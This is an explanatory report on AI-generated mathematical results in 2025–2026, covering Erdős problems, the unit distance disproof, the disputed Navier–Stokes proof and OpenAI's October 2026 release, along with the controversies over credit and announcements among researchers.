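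Some commentators treated the October posts as evidence about AI progress in general. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that OpenAI's path to "super-intelligent machines is looking ever fuzzier", and that the model had regurgitated answers from the internet "as its own". Landymore accused ChatGPT of copying "someone else's homework". But in the Erdős searches GPT-5 had identified the sources of the solutions, and people at OpenAI had described the results badly. The episode is good evidence that readers should distrust the company's announcements, but it provides very little evidence about how far away superintelligence is, since nobody had tested whether GPT-5 could solve the ten problems without the papers.

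### Counting the new solutions

According to The Decoder, Bubeck said on the podcast in April 2026 that ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal models had produced more than ten new solutions worth publishing in journals.

The first attempts by outsiders repeated the October mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student working with his friend Liam Price, posted a solution to problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the pair then used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728 by 4 January, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Bloom was surprised that most of the new solutions in this period came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, not from AI companies.

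The best independent record is a wiki that Tao started. According to Howlett, AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" between October and mid-February, mostly through literature search. In at least two cases a model had found an original proof with little human input. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, counts the entries up to 30 June 2026:

| Kind of AI contribution | Problems |
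|---|---|
| AI alone, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI alone, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI alone, building on earlier work | 37 |
| Humans and AI together | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |

The same problem can appear in more than one row, and the wiki includes partial, unverified and incorrect results. It also covers every company's models and runs two months past the podcast. Bubeck's "more than ten" is therefore plausible, but the wiki isn't enough to confirm it. "Worth publishing" is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques.

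The failures are harder to count because, as Tao warned, people rarely publish them. The Decoder describes a database of attempts on Erdős problems in which models succeeded only one or two percent of the time, mostly on easier problems.

### The unit distance conjecture

The result that changed most minds came on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid with spacing 1 gives nearly 2n. A point well inside that grid has four points at distance 1 but sixteen at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives nearly 8n pairs.

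With better choices than 65, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The extra exponent, C/log log n, slowly falls to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) credits Will Sawin of Princeton with showing that δ can be 0.014.

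The construction generalises the grid, whose points can be treated as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems, whose members have f complex coordinates instead of one. Some members have absolute value exactly 1 in every coordinate. Two points that differ by such a member are one unit apart in each coordinate, so keeping one coordinate and discarding the rest still gives two points in the plane one unit apart. If there are n points, with n at most A^f, and at least B^f such pairs, with B larger than A, then the number of pairs is at least n^(log B/log A), and that exponent stays above 1 however large f becomes. The hard part is finding number systems that keep B above A as f grows. The model did this using theorems that were well known in algebraic number theory but that nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

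Nine outside mathematicians recruited by OpenAI, including Bloom, checked the proof and published a simpler version. Alon, Bloom and colleagues note in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The result no longer depends on the nine mathematicians' word, because the proof has since been translated into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the 18-page proof grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because one of the theorems it cites was missing from Lean's library.

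Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, first heard of the result from Bubeck on a Zoom call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening "adjusting my world view". In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, he recalls his relief at learning the next morning that the result was a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things. He still wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

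Bloom was also less impressed once he learned that the result was a counterexample. He thinks people missed it because few would spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, using number theory that few geometers know. But he agrees that the AI solved a problem for which Erdős had offered $500.

### The ten results of August

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of its Astra model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. Three of the problems are on Bloom's site. Problem 183 is to find how large a group of people can be if every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours and no three people are joined by lines of a single colour. With two colours the limit is five people, and the model proved that the limit rises faster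 than any exponential as k grows. Problems 146 and 180 concern how many links a network can have if it must avoid certain patterns.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments, while people helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. It puts the cost of finding the ten solutions at roughly $2,000, but doesn't say how many other problems the model tried. Epoch AI's test gives some idea of how often such attempts fail. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems still open that August, and a pre-release version of Astra solved two of them with a budget of $300 per problem. Further attempts raised the total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. These results somewhat understate the model's mathematical ability, because the model had to write every proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*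 (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's large release that month.

Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions to the unit distance problem and to problems 146 and 183 a "watershed moment", because mathematicians had written many papers on all three. Bloom's assessment is more credible because he had publicly corrected OpenAI in October 2025 and criticised the use of his site as a benchmark.

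What models did with other problems in 2026 doesn't make the 2025 posts accurate, because the ten problems Weil called unsolved already had published solutions. Bubeck's claim that acceleration had begun holds up better. People moved 111 problems to "solved" in the twenty months before September 2025, and AI then helped move about 100 in roughly four months. Much of that was catching up with old papers, and the site was also attracting more visitors. But the expectation behind the posts, that models would soon solve Erdős problems themselves, proved right within a few months.

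## The September 2026 dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The model proved that a fluid obeying them in three dimensions, starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, so there is little doubt that it is correct.

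Credit for the proof was disputed. About twelve hours earlier, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, had published closely related results. The results came with a statement about how OpenAI, and Bubeck in particular, had treated the two.

### What each team proved

The main equation is Newton's second law applied to a small parcel of fluid:

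∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity and p is its pressure. The left-hand side is the parcel's acceleration. The terms on the right represent the forces acting on it: differences in pressure, friction with neighbouring fluid (ν is the viscosity, high for honey and low for water) and an outside force f, such as the push of a propeller. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Mathematicians call either problem "forced" if it includes f and "unforced" if f is zero.

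Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the prize problem, which contains four statements. A is that an unforced fluid always stays smooth in infinite space, and B is that it does so in a space that repeats itself. C and D are that a smooth force can make a smooth motion break down in those same two settings. A proof of any one of the four settles the problem, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces proofs of C and D. Because C and D involve a force, the result leaves open whether an unforced fluid can break down.

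C and D are hard because the force f must be smooth. Without that requirement, you could write down any motion that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equation and define f as whatever is left over. That force would normally be infinite too, so this would prove nothing.

The motion in OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster. A simpler example, a round core whose speed grows 2.5 times whenever its width halves, shows how speed can become infinite while energy stays finite. The core's energy depends on speed squared times volume, so it falls to 6.25/8, or 78%, at each halving. Each halving takes a fifth as long as the one before, because the fluid has half as far to go at 2.5 times the speed, so infinitely many halvings take only 1.25 times as long as the first. Friction grows tenfold each time, but the acceleration from the fluid's own motion grows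 12.5-fold and outweighs it. OpenAI's vortex is long and thin, so its numbers differ. The difficult part is making these enormous terms cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains.

Both teams' forced results build on the work of Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the two construct an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into an "infinite cascade" that breaks down. Most of the field was instead searching for breakdowns with computer simulations. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough, just as the slopes of ever finer smooth ripples can add up to infinity. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this method to produce a breakdown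 in a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. The remaining step was to make the force smooth.

| Result | Found by | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, using several companies' models | Checked in Lean on 22 August |
| Euler, no force | OpenAI | Found in early September |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth force | OpenAI | Found on 5 September, then checked in Lean |
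| An easier version of Navier–Stokes, with weaker friction | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Lean check unfinished |

OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on forced Euler, and the pair do not claim to have solved the full Navier–Stokes problem. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

### "Very little human input"

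Bubeck first told Alpöge about the proof in a text message, where he described it as the work of an internal model "with very little human input". However, OpenAI's published account describes a lot of human input.

The company had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set the model to work on all the open ones and some easier problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Many copies of the model worked as agents that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message one another. The researchers gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others.

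After nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours, the researchers decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They took agents off the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. They switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.

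The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments a model writes in. Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars.

None of the human contributions on this list is an idea about fluids. Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. So his phrase is fair if it refers to the mathematical content. But a mathematician who reads it will picture someone typing in the problem and waiting, and Buckmaster says that is what OpenAI first told him. By his account, colleagues sent Bubeck corrections over an internal chat during their call,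 and he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, had tried Euler first and had used Codex to write the prompt it had shown Buckmaster. OpenAI's account, published two days later, confirms that the team chose easier problems and steered the agents.

The rumour also helped. In August 2025 Bubeck had picked a paper knowing that a better bound existed. This time his colleagues picked problems believing that somebody had just solved two of them, which gave them a good reason to spend millions of dollars on a problem that had been open for about 90 years.

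### The calls of 6 September

Buckmaster spoke twice that Sunday with Bubeck and another OpenAI employee. Scientific American reported that he published his statement at 11:58 p.m. on Monday. Bubeck answered on X the next day. Within half an hour, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him, writing that everyone involved had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives the most detailed account of Bubeck's side.

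| Point | Buckmaster | Bubeck |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted OpenAI's effort | Information about the pair's work had reached the company | Viral rumours that Anthropic had solved two Millennium problems |
| Offers of credit | The pair post Euler and OpenAI posts Navier–Stokes a day later, or Buckmaster alone writes up OpenAI's proof and acknowledges the model | Options the two sides brainstormed, including Buckmaster as lead author of a rewrite |
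| Alpöge | Bubeck twice said he wanted him removed from authorship | It "would be simpler" if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, but Bubeck "never ever" asked to remove him from his own work |
| The career remark | "Why would you ruin your career?", in reply to his warning that he would go public | He asked why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations |

Buckmaster and Bubeck disagree less about authorship than the headlines suggested. In Buckmaster's statement, the complaint about Alpöge comes straight after the offer to let Buckmaster alone write up Navier–Stokes. Bubeck says he was talking about a rewrite of that proof, and that it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to author OpenAI's work. If so, both agree that Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name left off the Navier–Stokes paper, and Bubeck's denial concerns the Euler paper.

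However, his text message had made a different promise: "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan". Bubeck has confirmed that the screenshot of this message is genuine, which makes it better evidence than anyone's memory of the calls. The offer changed because he had sent the message believing that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, and he learned only on the call that they had solved Euler. The offer was still odd, since the accolades for a proof normally go to whoever found it, and Buckmaster turned down both versions.

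Bubeck adds that the pair had admitted using Anthropic's internal models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster says the collaboration was purely personal and that he paid for his group's tools from his own research funds. Both accounts could be true. Alpöge stayed off the calls, which Bubeck says made him feel he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy.

Bubeck apologised for the career remark, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". It was his second public apology in a year, after the one over the Erdős posts. He says he took the remark back immediately, and that it followed "a litany of slander" and a threat to go to the press. Only Bubeck's word supports the retraction and the slander, and only Buckmaster reports a further reply, "I don't have to be nice". Even in Bubeck's version, a senior researcher at a very powerful company warned an academic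 that speaking publicly could damage his career, so it is not surprising that Buckmaster heard a threat.

### Could the pair's drafts have helped the model?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked on the call whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. He says that he was told the model did not look up user data and that he got no answer about training.

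OpenAI has since denied that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. Brown wrote that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web. OpenAI thinks the pair's Codex sessions probably contributed nothing to its models' training, but says it "cannot rule out" that they contributed de-identified data. Such data has had identifying details removed, but a proof is just as useful to a model without its author's name.

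The dates do not rule out that OpenAI trained its new model on the pair's drafts, since they obtained their Euler proof on 15 August, almost two weeks before training began. Whether OpenAI was allowed to do so may depend on the kind of account they used. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that it is unclear whether Buckmaster had an enterprise agreement or an individual plan.

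Buckmaster is suspicious mainly because almost nobody else he knew of was attacking Navier–Stokes through a smooth force, and he doubts that a model given only the problem would arrive at that approach within days. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck agreed at a press briefing on 8 September that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. But the similarity is weak evidence of copying, because statements C and D of the official problem explicitly allow a force, OpenAI had assigned groups of agents to them, and the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were public.

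There is some evidence against copying. If the model had absorbed the pair's drafts, it would most likely have reproduced their forced Euler result. Instead it solved the unforced problem, by what Bubeck calls totally different means. If detailed information about the pair's work had leaked to Bubeck, he would hardly have offered them priority for a theorem they had not proved. Copying therefore looks less likely than not, but only OpenAI can check. TNW suggests that the company could help settle the question by releasing its agents' logs.

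### The prize and the mathematicians

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim it. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on 11 September, says that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that the institute would assign credit under its existing rules. Those rules require a wait of at least two years, according to Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026). They also let the institute include earlier researchers in the award if a solution depends crucially on their insights. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted that clause and imagined the whole prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the institute can't give it to an AI. The institute's latest statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, defends the "unhurried"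 process and makes no decision.

Mathematicians in general were much less patient. On 11 September, after a week of discussion, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accept that models can now solve important open problems, but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They argue that a solved problem used to be a sign that somebody had understood something new, and that companies that optimise for solutions may get them without that understanding.

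第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises another complaint, that hasty announcements leave no time to write a proper paper, extract the new ideas or cite earlier work. The Navier–Stokes dispute was a recent example. Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks making the Euler proof readable, but after word leaked, he and Alpöge published a version that he called "AI slop".

Terence Tao signed the declaration a few months after appearing in an OpenAI promotional video. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) quotes him calling the video "that infamous advertisement". More than 7,000 people signed within a week, but Timothy Gowers did not, and he published his reasons. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies from Timothy Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, and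 M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich. Nguyen expects the objections to age badly, because mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish.

The declaration goes against Bubeck's use of mathematics as a measure of progress, but it does not show that the measure is inaccurate. A famous problem can be an excellent test of a model even if mathematicians would rather have solved it themselves. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that he was very happy for Buckmaster and added, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves."

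### The release of 6 October

OpenAI was more careful with its next large release, consulting an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository with rules for correcting and citing the papers, and promises better citations and clearer writing in future.

The repository held 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result on roughly 9% of them. By the company's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems attempted, and proved special cases for another 27%.

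Publishing the number of attempts answers one of the main objections to Bubeck's earlier announcements, that they didn't say how many attempts had failed. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but there were about eleven attempts for every result. If the failures took as long as the successes, the average is about 32 hours per result.

People did far less for most of these results than they had for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says a single agent produced most of them from a single prompt (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). "Very little human input" would have described these results well. But the company published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check the rest.

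About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions state the same problems as the papers, which people still have to check. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. That is a small number for 722 papers, but four days is very little time to find errors in the papers without Lean proofs.

Those papers can also depend on one another. One of the most important results concerns equations built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication. The model's 62-page paper presents a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed either, so an error in one of them could invalidate it.

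The most celebrated result does have a Lean proof, which outsiders have replicated. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on the middle line of a strip from 0 to 1. Before October, mathematicians could exclude only a thin, narrowing region at each edge of the strip. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which excludes a quarter of the strip. OpenAI says that its standard procedure did not produce this result, so the three-hour average does not apply to it. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.
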